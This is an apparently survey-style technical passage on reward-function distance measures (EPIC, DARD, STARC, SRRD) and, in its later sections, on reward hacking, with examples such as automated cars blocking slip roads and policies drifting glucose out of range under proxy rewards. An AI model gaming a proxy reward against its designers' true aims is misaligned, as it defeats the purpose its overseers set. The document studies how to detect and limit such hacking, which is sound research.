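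Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box can check it only on the transitions the test visits. The rollout test has this limit too, but training on Mirage helped by leading the agent to the place where the reward was wrong. Adding rollouts from a policy trained on the candidate reward would help EPIC in the same way, but it would require the training that EPIC was meant to avoid.

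### Distances in recent studies

Researchers now use EPIC mostly to compare learned or automatically written rewards with a benchmark's own reward. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that reward an agent according to how well a camera image matches a written goal. The fine-tuning used simple facts about each task, for instance that a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. In a pole-balancing task, the EPIC distance to the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28, equivalent to a rise in correlation from 0.63 to 0.85. In the other three tasks, the distance fell by between 0.03 and 0.08. The fine-tuning used no true rewards, although the starting models had already had some training on them.

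In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards written by a language model were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reward on robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the mostly locomotion tasks, they were 0.3 to 0.45 away, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The model's rewards clearly reflected the tasks, but their closeness to the benchmark's reward did not predict which of them trained the best policy. One possible reason is that most of these distances lie in a narrow band, whereas in PointMaze the good and bad rewards were far apart. Another is that the transitions came from a policy that already did the task well, the kind of coverage under which Mirage looked almost perfect, so the distances provide little information about how the rewards treat mistakes an agent might make on the way to a good policy.

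Some studies use a simpler formula. If a reward depends only on the current state, its canonical form is γR(s′) minus a constant, so correlating the two rewards directly gives the same distance. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) keeps the canonical form for rewards that don't depend on the action, but notes that its last term can be dropped because a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

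*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its score on the plain correlation, using a benchmark of 2,454 text-based trajectories from tasks such as household chores and online shopping. A program reads each trajectory and estimates at every step how close the agent is to its goal. One trained critic scored 0.74, slightly worse than the 0.71 expected of unrelated rewards. The paper's proposed method, which breaks each description into objects and their properties, scored 60% lower.

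Their version calculates a separate correlation for each trajectory and then averages the distances, which weakens the test. A program whose estimates rise from 0 to 0.1 in one successful run and from 0 to 1 in another can get a perfect score on both, although an agent comparing the two runs would strongly prefer the second. The formula is also undefined for a run in which the true reward never changes, such as a failed run scored 0 throughout, so a tester needs a separate rule for those runs. Calculating one correlation over the transitions from all the trajectories would avoid both problems.

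### Without a ground-truth reward

All these studies had a ground truth to compare against, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends distance metrics mainly for that situation. Gleave and colleagues also suggest two ways to use EPIC without a ground truth.

A designer can learn several reward functions by different methods or from different data, measure the distance between every pair, and look for clusters. If three candidates lie within 0.1 of one another and two others are about 0.7 from every other candidate, the three are more likely to be right, because different methods or data produced nearly the same reward. The designer could then study one of the three closely and expect the findings to hold roughly for the other two.

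A cluster is more trustworthy when its members are more independent. Three rewards learned from the same videos may agree because all three miss what the videos don't show, such as force. Clustering is therefore better at finding outliers than at proving that the majority is correct. Even an outlier is worth examining before the designer discards it, because it may capture something the others miss.

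The alternative is to build a trusted proxy. If the true reward exists but is expensive to consult, for example because experts have to judge each transition, the designer can collect one large set of judgements, fit a proxy reward to them, and compare all later candidates with the proxy. The triangle inequality limits the resulting error. If the proxy is at most 0.05 from the truth and a candidate is 0.10 from the proxy, the candidate is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the truth. A second candidate at 0.60 from the proxy is certainly farther from the truth, but one at 0.15 might not be, because its possible range of 0.10 to 0.20 overlaps the first candidate's.

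This arithmetic holds only if every distance uses the same coverage distribution, and someone still has to establish the 0.05 by checking the proxy against the experts. The transitions for that check should include unusual situations as well as ordinary behaviour. If the experts never judged a transition near a mirage, the proxy may contain that mirage, and the candidates that share it would get the best scores.

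## Distances that account for the environment: DARD, STARC and sparse samples

EPIC's averages do not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so they are the same for a car on a dry road and a car on ice. They also include impossible transitions, which a learned reward may score arbitrarily. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

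Later distances use fewer of these transitions or ignore them altogether. In exchange, the tester has to know something about the environment.

### DARD: averaging over possible next states

The *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) keeps EPIC's two steps, which remove the shaping and then calculate the Pearson distance. It changes the averages in the first step by using a transition model, a program that predicts the next state from a state and an action. For a transition from s to s′, the tester picks random actions A and uses the model to draw S′, a state that could follow s, and S″, a state that could follow s′. The canonical form is

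C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

If a designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the second term cancels the potential of s′ and the third cancels the potential of s. These two terms also introduce the potentials of S″ and S′, which the last term cancels.

The last term can still include an impossible transition, because S″ is a successor of s′, not of S′. Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time and has just gone from cell 0 to cell 1. S′ could be cell −1 and S″ cell 2, so the average may include a jump of three cells. This is much closer to real behaviour than EPIC's jumps across the whole map.

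*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding randomly bouncing balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The table gives each reward's distance from the ground truth, measured on transitions from a random policy, and the ground-truth return of a policy trained on that reward. All figures are averages over five runs.

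| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| The same, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to the shaped reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| The same, with impossible transitions in its training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
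| Network trained on comparisons | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

The reward with added noise agrees with the shaped reward on every possible transition, and agents trained on it did just as well. But EPIC puts it almost as far from the ground truth as an unrelated reward would be. The same problem occurs with the fitted networks, which are a more realistic case. In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance fell from 0.69 to 0.01 when the training included impossible transitions, although this made no real difference to the trained agent.

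In Reacher, EPIC also ranks the two ordinary learned rewards in the wrong order. It puts the network trained on comparisons slightly closer to the true reward, even though its policy earned a return of only 33, compared with 82 for the other. DARD gets the order right, but its distances of 0.05 and 0.06 barely reflect the large difference in return. With transitions from an expert policy, the gap is wider, at 0.18 and 0.25.

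Bouncing Balls was a favourable test for DARD. One of the networks' inputs was the squared distance between s and s′, which becomes extreme when objects teleport. The researchers chose the inputs to expose this weakness. A hand-written reward can have the same weakness, since a penalty on squared speed becomes enormous for a jump across town.

The tester doesn't need a perfect transition model. When the researchers replaced the simulators' own rules with learned models, most distances barely changed. The exception was Reacher with expert transitions, where the distance for the fitted network fell from 0.18 to 0.14 because the rewards there were sensitive to small errors in the predicted position.

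DARD works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. Suppose a robot moves at most 1 centimetre per step and its reward is minus the distance to its target in metres. This reward varies by several units across a room, but DARD compares each step only with other steps from the same place, whose rewards differ by at most 0.02. A learned reward with random errors of 0.05 would look almost unrelated to the true reward, even if it correctly ranked long journeys.

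Skalse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that DARD's canonical form, unlike EPIC's, is not simply the original reward plus shaping, because its last term depends on s and s′ jointly. Nobody has shown that this form always preserves the ranking of policies. DARD was also introduced without a regret bound.

Their counterexample has three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whichever actions it takes. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. The rewards are interchangeable, but with γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all transitions, their DARD distance is 0.998. This result requires coverage that includes impossible transitions. If the coverage came from rollouts, as it did in the experiments above, both canonical rewards would be 0 everywhere and the correlation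 would be undefined.

### STARC: removing chance as well as shaping

Skalse and colleagues, who include Adam Gleave, the lead developer of EPIC, proposed a family of distances called STARC (*Standardised Reward Comparison*). These distances ignore one more kind of change to a reward. Suppose a car that tries to change lanes succeeds 90% of the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has an expected value of 9, so a designer could give 9 in both cases without changing any policy's expected return. The technical name is *S′-redistribution*, because the change redistributes reward among the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of every action the same:

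E[R_B(s, a, S′)] = E[R_A(s, a, S′)] for every s and a

Impossible transitions have probability 0, so their rewards don't affect these averages. Combinations of shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment.

A STARC distance takes three steps. The tester canonicalises each reward so that shaping and S′-redistribution disappear, divides the result by its size, and measures the distance between the two results. Skalse and colleagues recommend a canonical form called *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

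c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, which can choose actions at random. S′ is drawn from the environment, so the result does not depend on the particular s′. The formula gives the expected gain from taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start.

In the two-state world used to explain EPIC, the agent could stay or switch, and γ was 0.5. R1 gave 1 for moving from a to b, and R3 gave 1 for staying in b. Under R1, a random policy has an expected return of 0.75 from a and 0.25 from b, so the canonical reward for switching from a is 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. This and the other canonical rewards match EPIC's because a random policy in this world makes every next state equally likely. The distance between R1 and R3 after scaling is 1.50. With the usual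 L₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squares), STARC runs from 0 to 2, so 1.50 corresponds to 0.75 on EPIC's scale.

Now suppose the next state is random whatever the agent does. Both actions in state a then have an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75, which equals V(a), so their canonical rewards are 0. The canonical rewards are also 0 in state b and under R3. All policies are equally good under both rewards, and STARC gives a distance of 0. EPIC still gives 0.75. DARD does too, because every transition in this world is possible.

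STARC changes abruptly between these cases. If each action works 50.1% of the time, the canonical rewards shrink by a factor of 500, but dividing by their size restores them and the distance is 1.50 again. Starting from a, the best and worst policies under R1 differ by about 0.0025 in expected return. STARC measures the share of the available return that an agent could lose, so the distance is large even though the possible loss is tiny. A tester should check the range of returns before worrying about a large distance.

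### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when the worst-case regret is small. Let W_A be the difference between the best and worst expected returns under the true reward R_A. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J_B(π₂) ≥ J_B(π₁),

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U · W_A · d(R_A, R_B)

The left side is the true return lost by moving from π₁ to a policy with at least as high a return under R_B. If the distance is sound, a small value guarantees that no such move loses much of the available return. EPIC's original bound covers only policies that are optimal for each reward, but this bound also covers the policy of an agent that stops partway through training.

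A distance is *complete* if there is a constant L above 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J_B(π₂) ≥ J_B(π₁) satisfies

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≥ L · W_A · d(R_A, R_B)

A large distance then means that a harmful move exists. The full definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be 0 if all policies are equally good under each one. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions.

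Geometry helps explain why. Each policy makes each transition with some discounted frequency, and its expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of frequencies, and the agent moves as far as it can in that direction. If two rewards point in nearly the same direction, an agent that optimises one cannot lose much under the other. Only directions in which a policy can move matter. In a world with two states and two actions, a reward function consists of eight numbers, but canonicalisation leaves only two degrees of freedom.

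Any two distances that are both sound and complete must agree up to constant factors. Let w be the worst-case regret as a share of W_A. If d₁ is complete, L₁d₁ ≤ w, and if d₂ is sound, w ≤ U₂d₂. Therefore

d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂

Swapping the two distances gives the limit in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. But the constants can be large. If U₂/L₁ is 10, two rewards that are 0.05 apart under one distance could be 0.5 apart under the other, and the two distances could rank candidate rewards differently.

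### Why EPIC's regret bound is not enough

EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound, because the bound is proportional to the reward's magnitude, which can be far larger than the range of returns the agent can influence.

Suppose the road turns dry or wet at random at every step. R_A gives 100 for dry and −100 for wet, plus 1 for driving carefully or −1 for driving recklessly. R_B is the same except that careful driving gets −1 and reckless driving gets 1. The car can't affect the weather, so the best policy under R_B is the worst under R_A, and its regret is 100% of the range between the best and worst policies under R_A. Yet the weather accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01.

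With γ = 0.5, the car loses a return of 4. This doesn't contradict EPIC's bound, which scales with the size of the reward, about 100 here. Skalse and colleagues argue that it is better to measure the loss against the range of returns that policies can achieve, because 4 is the most any policy can lose here. Like this example, their general proof takes two opposite rewards, shrinks them, and adds a large common part that no policy can influence.

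EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and only one action in one of the states earns a reward. The first reward function gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves to the other. The second swaps these numbers. Both rank policies by the discounted number of times they take this action, so the rankings are identical in every environment. With γ = 0.5, EPIC still puts the two reward functions 0.74 apart. EPIC is independent of the environment, but that can't justify this distance, because there is no environment where the two disagree.

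The table compares the distances on these examples. In every example, the next state is random and all transitions have equal weight. The STARC values are halved to put them on EPIC's scale.

| Rewards compared | How they rank policies | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R3, when actions have no effect | All policies tie | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Same weather, opposite driving | In opposite orders | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
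| One rewarded action, with the outcomes swapped | Identically | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

### Which distance tracks regret best?

The theorems don't establish how well each distance predicts regret in practice, so Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards. They generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so for each random pair they compared one reward with 16 mixtures of the two, ranging from slightly to completely different. They measured regret for the optimal policies only, as a share of the range of returns, and averaged it over both directions.

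The next table shows how strongly each measure correlated with regret. In the L₂ column, the L₂ norm is used both to scale the rewards and to measure the distance. The last column shows the best result among all the norms tested.

| Canonical form | L₂ norm | Best norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |

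VAL did better than EPIC's form in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular combination. But much of the gap between EPIC and STARC disappears when each uses its best norm, and the measure with the top score isn't a STARC distance, because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. The choice of norm also matters within the STARC family, whose members' correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 even though all of them are sound and complete.

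How the researchers generated the environments helps explain these results. Each action could lead to only about five of the 32 states, but the random rewards had values for all 32. About five-sixths of the values in each reward therefore belonged to transitions that practically never happened. Standard EPIC counts these values, while VAL ignores them. The best norms for EPIC and DARD, and for VAL without averaging, weight each transition by its probability, which has a similar effect.

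This test was hard for EPIC because the rewards had independent random numbers for every next state, which a designer rarely writes. In a deterministic environment where the reward depends only on the state and action, there is no S′-redistribution to remove. The results are good evidence that a distance should not count impossible transitions and chance outcomes when the tester knows the environment, but STARC's advantage probably won't be as large on ordinary tasks.

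### Two equivalent rewards, 0.90 apart

In a large environment, the tester has to estimate V, usually with a neural network, and approximate the distance from samples. This only requires sampling next states, which is possible wherever an agent can train. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, comparing four rewards with the ground truth. The exact distances below follow from the definition, except the one for the random reward, which is approximate because that reward is only approximately unrelated to the ground truth.

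| Reward compared with the ground truth | Estimated STARC distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ground truth plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | not known |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Minus the ground truth | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is as expected, but the estimated distance between the equivalent reward and the ground truth is 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise in either direction increases it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the opposite reward is too low, at 1.71 instead of 2. The noise seems to move all the distances towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 instead of 1, and 1.71 corresponds to −0.46 instead of −1.

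Errors in V are one likely source of noise. The experiment used γ = 0.99, so V can be up to 100 times as large as the reward for one step. A 1% error in V can then be as large as the reward the tester wants to measure. DARD avoids this problem because it averages actual rewards, and in its own Reacher test the shaped reward had a distance of 0.

A tester who uses STARC on a large task should therefore include a control, such as the ground truth with random shaping. If the control has a distance of 0.90, a candidate at 0.95 may also be equivalent to the ground truth. In this experiment, a fixed rule such as "reject anything above 0.3" would have rejected a reward equivalent to the ground truth.

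### When most transitions are missing

All these methods assume that the tester can look up the reward for any transition a formula needs. Sometimes the tester has only recorded transitions and their rewards, for example from hospital records. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how few transitions such data may contain. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

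Missing transitions distort EPIC's averages. The usual estimate sums the recorded rewards but divides by the full number of transitions, including the missing ones. If only two of eight next states are recorded and their rewards average 10, the estimate is 20/8 = 2.5.

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect of missing transitions on EPIC in a world with eight states and one action. Every transition had a true reward of 1, to which they added random shaping with potentials of up to 20. They did this 1,000 times, each time calculating EPIC's canonical reward for the same transition. The result should always be the same, and its standard deviation was 0 when no transitions were missing. The standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

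Their alternative, the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD), builds its averages from the transitions on record. For a transition from s to s′, let S₁ be the recorded successors of s′ and S₂ those of s. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions and S₄ their next states. S₅ and S₆ are the successors of S₁ and S₂. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

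The first three averages cancel the potentials of s and s′ but introduce those of S₁ to S₄, which the other four averages remove. Most of the formula uses states that directly follow one another, which a record of real behaviour is likely to contain. Only the last two averages combine states that may be far apart, so most of the missing transitions occur there. No average depends on both s and s′; such dependence was one of the objections to DARD.

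Nyanhongo and colleagues proved upper bounds on how much shaping remains when such transitions are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds make SRRD look somewhat better than it is, because the proof divides the remaining shaping by the number of terms in each formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others.

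They then compared pairs of equivalent rewards in a 20-by-20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, with shaping one to five times as large as the reward. The correct distance was 0, and SRRD approached it with fewer recorded transitions than DARD or EPIC needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the recorded transitions covered less than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation. However, every pair in this experiment was equivalent, so a measure that always returned 0 would have scored best.

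Another experiment tested whether the distances could also separate different rewards. The researchers recorded several agents in each of seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and intensive-care records. They assigned or inferred a reward function for each batch of behaviour, then used each distance to find a new reward function's nearest neighbours and identified the agent behind it from their labels. Four kinds of reward in each domain gave 28 cases. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 cases and than DARD in 24. It was about 4 percentage points more accurate than EPIC on average. The largest gap was in a simulated drone battle, where SRRD identified the agent correctly for 78% of the rewards and EPIC for 64%.

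This shows that SRRD is better at recognising rewards from the same source when data are scarce. It doesn't show that SRRD predicts regret better, because the experiment didn't involve training agents on the rewards. SRRD leaves S′-redistribution in place, so like EPIC it would put the careful and reckless driving rewards 0.01 apart. It also takes more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC needs on the order of a million calculations, while SRRD and DARD may need a billion.

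### Choosing a distance

STARC is the best choice when the tester knows the environment where the agent will work and can calculate V accurately. In a small simulated task, the calculation is exact and the distance gives both upper and lower bounds on regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V takes repeated computation, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. The objection is partly valid for large tasks, although evaluating one fixed random policy is usually easier than training a good one. Sampling also brings back the problem of the Mirage reward, since an estimate can miss an error somewhere that was never sampled.

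The case for EPIC is stronger when nobody knows how the environment will behave after deployment. Its regret bound can use one constant for all environments, while STARC's constants may change with each. A STARC distance of 0 may also become positive when the environment changes. For example, if a simulator fault makes the steering useless, all rewards look equivalent until someone repairs the fault. Skalse and colleagues answer that the tester should use the transitions of the deployment environment. A tester who isn't sure what those are could calculate STARC for several plausible environments, such as dry, wet and icy roads, and report the largest distance.

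DARD is a reasonable compromise for a learned reward in a physical setting where the laws of motion will stay the same but V is hard to estimate. If the tester has only a set of recorded rewards and can't query the reward functions on new transitions, SRRD is the better choice.

Calculating both EPIC and STARC can also be useful. If EPIC is large and STARC is small, the two rewards differ mainly on chance outcomes or on transitions that the simulator never produces. The tester can then look at the transitions where the canonical rewards differ most and judge whether any could happen in actual use.

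## Why a reward can pass these tests and still fail in training

Most of these tests check a reward function on a limited sample of behaviour. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest return, which may lie outside the sample.

Suppose a task has 1,000 possible trajectories, numbered from 1 for the worst to 1,000 for the best. A reward function ranks trajectories 2 to 1,000 in the correct order but puts trajectory 1 above them all. It reverses only the 999 pairs that include trajectory 1, out of 499,500 pairs in total. Kendall's tau and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient are therefore both 1 − 2 × 999/499,500 = 0.996, even though an agent that maximises this reward picks the worst trajectory.

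A small sample will probably miss the error. If a tester ranks 12 randomly chosen trajectories, there is a 1.2% chance that the sample includes trajectory 1. If it doesn't, the reward function gets a perfect score.

The harm depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose it looks at a random selection of trajectories and picks the one with the highest reward:

| Trajectories searched | Chance of picking the worst | Average number of the trajectory picked |
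|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 10 | 1% | 901 |
| 30 | 3% | 940 |
| 100 | 10% | 892 |
| 500 | 50% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

More searching helps at first but later does harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A designer who saw the average rise from 500 to 940 might reasonably expect more training to raise it further.

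### A small average error

Designers often judge a learned reward by its average error on a set of examples, which can be misleading. Suppose the true returns rise evenly from 0 for trajectory 1 to 1 for trajectory 1,000, and a learned reward gets every return right except that of trajectory 1, which it puts at 1.01. The average error is about 0.001, but an agent that maximizes the learned reward will choose trajectory 1, so the regret is 1, the whole range of true returns.

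A low enough error does rule this out. Let G be the true return, Ĝ the learned one, a the best trajectory and b the one that the learned reward ranks first. Since Ĝ(b) is at least Ĝ(a),

G(a) − G(b) ≤ [G(a) − Ĝ(a)] + [Ĝ(b) − G(b)]

The regret is therefore at most the sum of two errors. With 1,000 equally weighted trajectories, those two errors can't add up to more than 1,000 times the average error. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error must be at most 0.0001.

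If the weights are unequal, the multiplier is 1 divided by the smallest weight. If the data leave out a trajectory, no average error is small enough to give the guarantee. A task with two actions and 100 steps has about 10³⁰ possible action sequences, so no realistic data set could give this guarantee without further assumptions. A low error shows that the reward is accurate for behaviour like the examples, but training may produce quite different behaviour.

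### Why two rewards almost always conflict

In their work on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. As the first section explained, two reward functions avoid this across all randomised policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

Suppose the ground-truth reward and a proxy (a reward that stands in for it) both rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. The indifference point, the arrival rate at which driving is as good as staying parked, is 0.83 under the proxy and 0.99 under the ground truth. A policy that arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest is better than staying parked under the proxy but worse under the ground truth. The two rewards agree on all such gambles only if their indifference points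 are equal. The same argument works with any other policy in place of staying parked. So if the rewards agree on every gamble, each policy lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both, and the rankings are identical.

This argument mixes two policies by choosing one at the start and following it to the end, which is different from choosing between them again at every step. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once to pick a direction soon reaches an end, while one that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth. For policies that choose randomly at every step, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state, but nothing else about how the environment responds.

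The result also holds if a tester considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. A tester therefore can't dismiss the problem by assuming that training will produce a competent policy.

For a finite list of policies, there is a different reward that never contradicts the ground truth, provided the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. If the frequencies do all lie on one line, any two rewards that distinguish between the policies rank them either identically or in exactly opposite orders.

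This exception matters for testing because a reward can avoid every conflict on the listed policies by giving equal returns to two policies whose returns differ under the ground truth. The two rewards then don't rank all policies identically, so they must conflict once policies outside the list are included.

### Correlation that breaks under training

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that designers can come to trust such a reward because they usually picture ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that suits it. The paper therefore defines a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A learned reward that is accurate on behaviour like its training data also fits this definition. In the paper's terms, reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower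 true return than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the automated cars learn to maximise average speed, they block the motorway's slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely, while cars on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

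Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on how much such a policy can lose. It applies to any policy π that never takes an action in a state where the base policy would never take it:

(J(π) − J(base))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(J̃(π) − J̃(base))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

J and J̃ are the true and proxy returns, scaled to an average per step, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how much π's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. It is 0 if the two mixes are the same and grows quickly if π often does something that the base policy rarely does.

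A proxy can pass a correlation test and still lead to a large loss, as the example of the 1,000 trajectories shows. Suppose each trajectory is a single action whose true reward is its number, and the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives trajectory 1 a reward of 1,001. If the base policy chooses at random, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.994. For an agent that always picks trajectory 1, the χ² divergence from the base policy is 999, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 1.74 standard deviations. The actual loss is 1.73.

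Now suppose the agent chooses at random among the 100 trajectories with the highest proxy reward. χ² is then only 9, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.24 standard deviations. The actual gain is 1.53, even though the 100 include the worst trajectory. The same correlation is therefore strong evidence about how this cautious policy will perform, but almost no evidence about the fully optimised one.

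Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return during training. Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares the action probabilities of the trained and base policies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing actions isn't enough in tasks with many steps. In a diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Their penalty also counts changes in the states the policy reaches.

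The table gives the median true return over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with the χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
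| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet unrestricted training made the true return worse. The penalty prevented this every time, although in the pandemic task it achieved little of the possible improvement. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true return. A designer without a ground-truth reward would need another way to choose it. The theorem suggests a value, but calculating it requires an estimate of r.

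### How often the worst case happens

The theorem about hackable rewards counts any reversal as a conflict, however small or rare. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. A proxy may undervalue an excellent policy that no agent would have found anyway. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand and found that training led to hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues took their traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks from that work because those tasks were known examples of hacking, so their five out of five doesn't show how common the problem is.

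In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied far more cases. They generated small environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true return fell from an earlier peak. In the rest, it didn't fall this way, although the final policy wasn't necessarily good. This is fairly strong evidence that typical outcomes are better than the worst-case theorem implies. But the rewards were random and the environments had at most a few hundred states, so the rate for a real driving reward could be quite different.

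They also explain why the true return often rises before it falls. Suppose a delivery car can adjust only two things: x, the share of deliveries it completes, and y, the share of the time it speeds. Both start at 0.5. The true reward is x − 0.5y, but the proxy is x + 0.3y. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest takes the car to x = 1 and y = 0.65, and the true reward rises from 0.25 to 0.675. The car now completes every delivery, so it can raise the proxy further only by speeding more. By the time y reaches 1, the true reward has fallen to 0.5.

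Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. Their rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. This angle is one of the STARC distances. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the delivery example, the angle is 43° and the threshold is 0.72. The proxy gains 1.04 per unit until x reaches 1 and 0.3 per unit after that, so the rule stops training at the peak.

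The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guards against every true reward within the angle θ, including many whose return would have kept rising. If the true reward had been x + 0.5y, for example, stopping at x = 1 would have lost reward for no benefit. The rule makes most sense where a fall in the true return would be much worse than a missed gain. A designer who underestimates θ may still stop too late.

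### Treating the written reward as evidence

Stopping training early limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't show what is wrong with it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as only evidence about what the designer wants, with a meaning that depends on the environments the designer had in mind.

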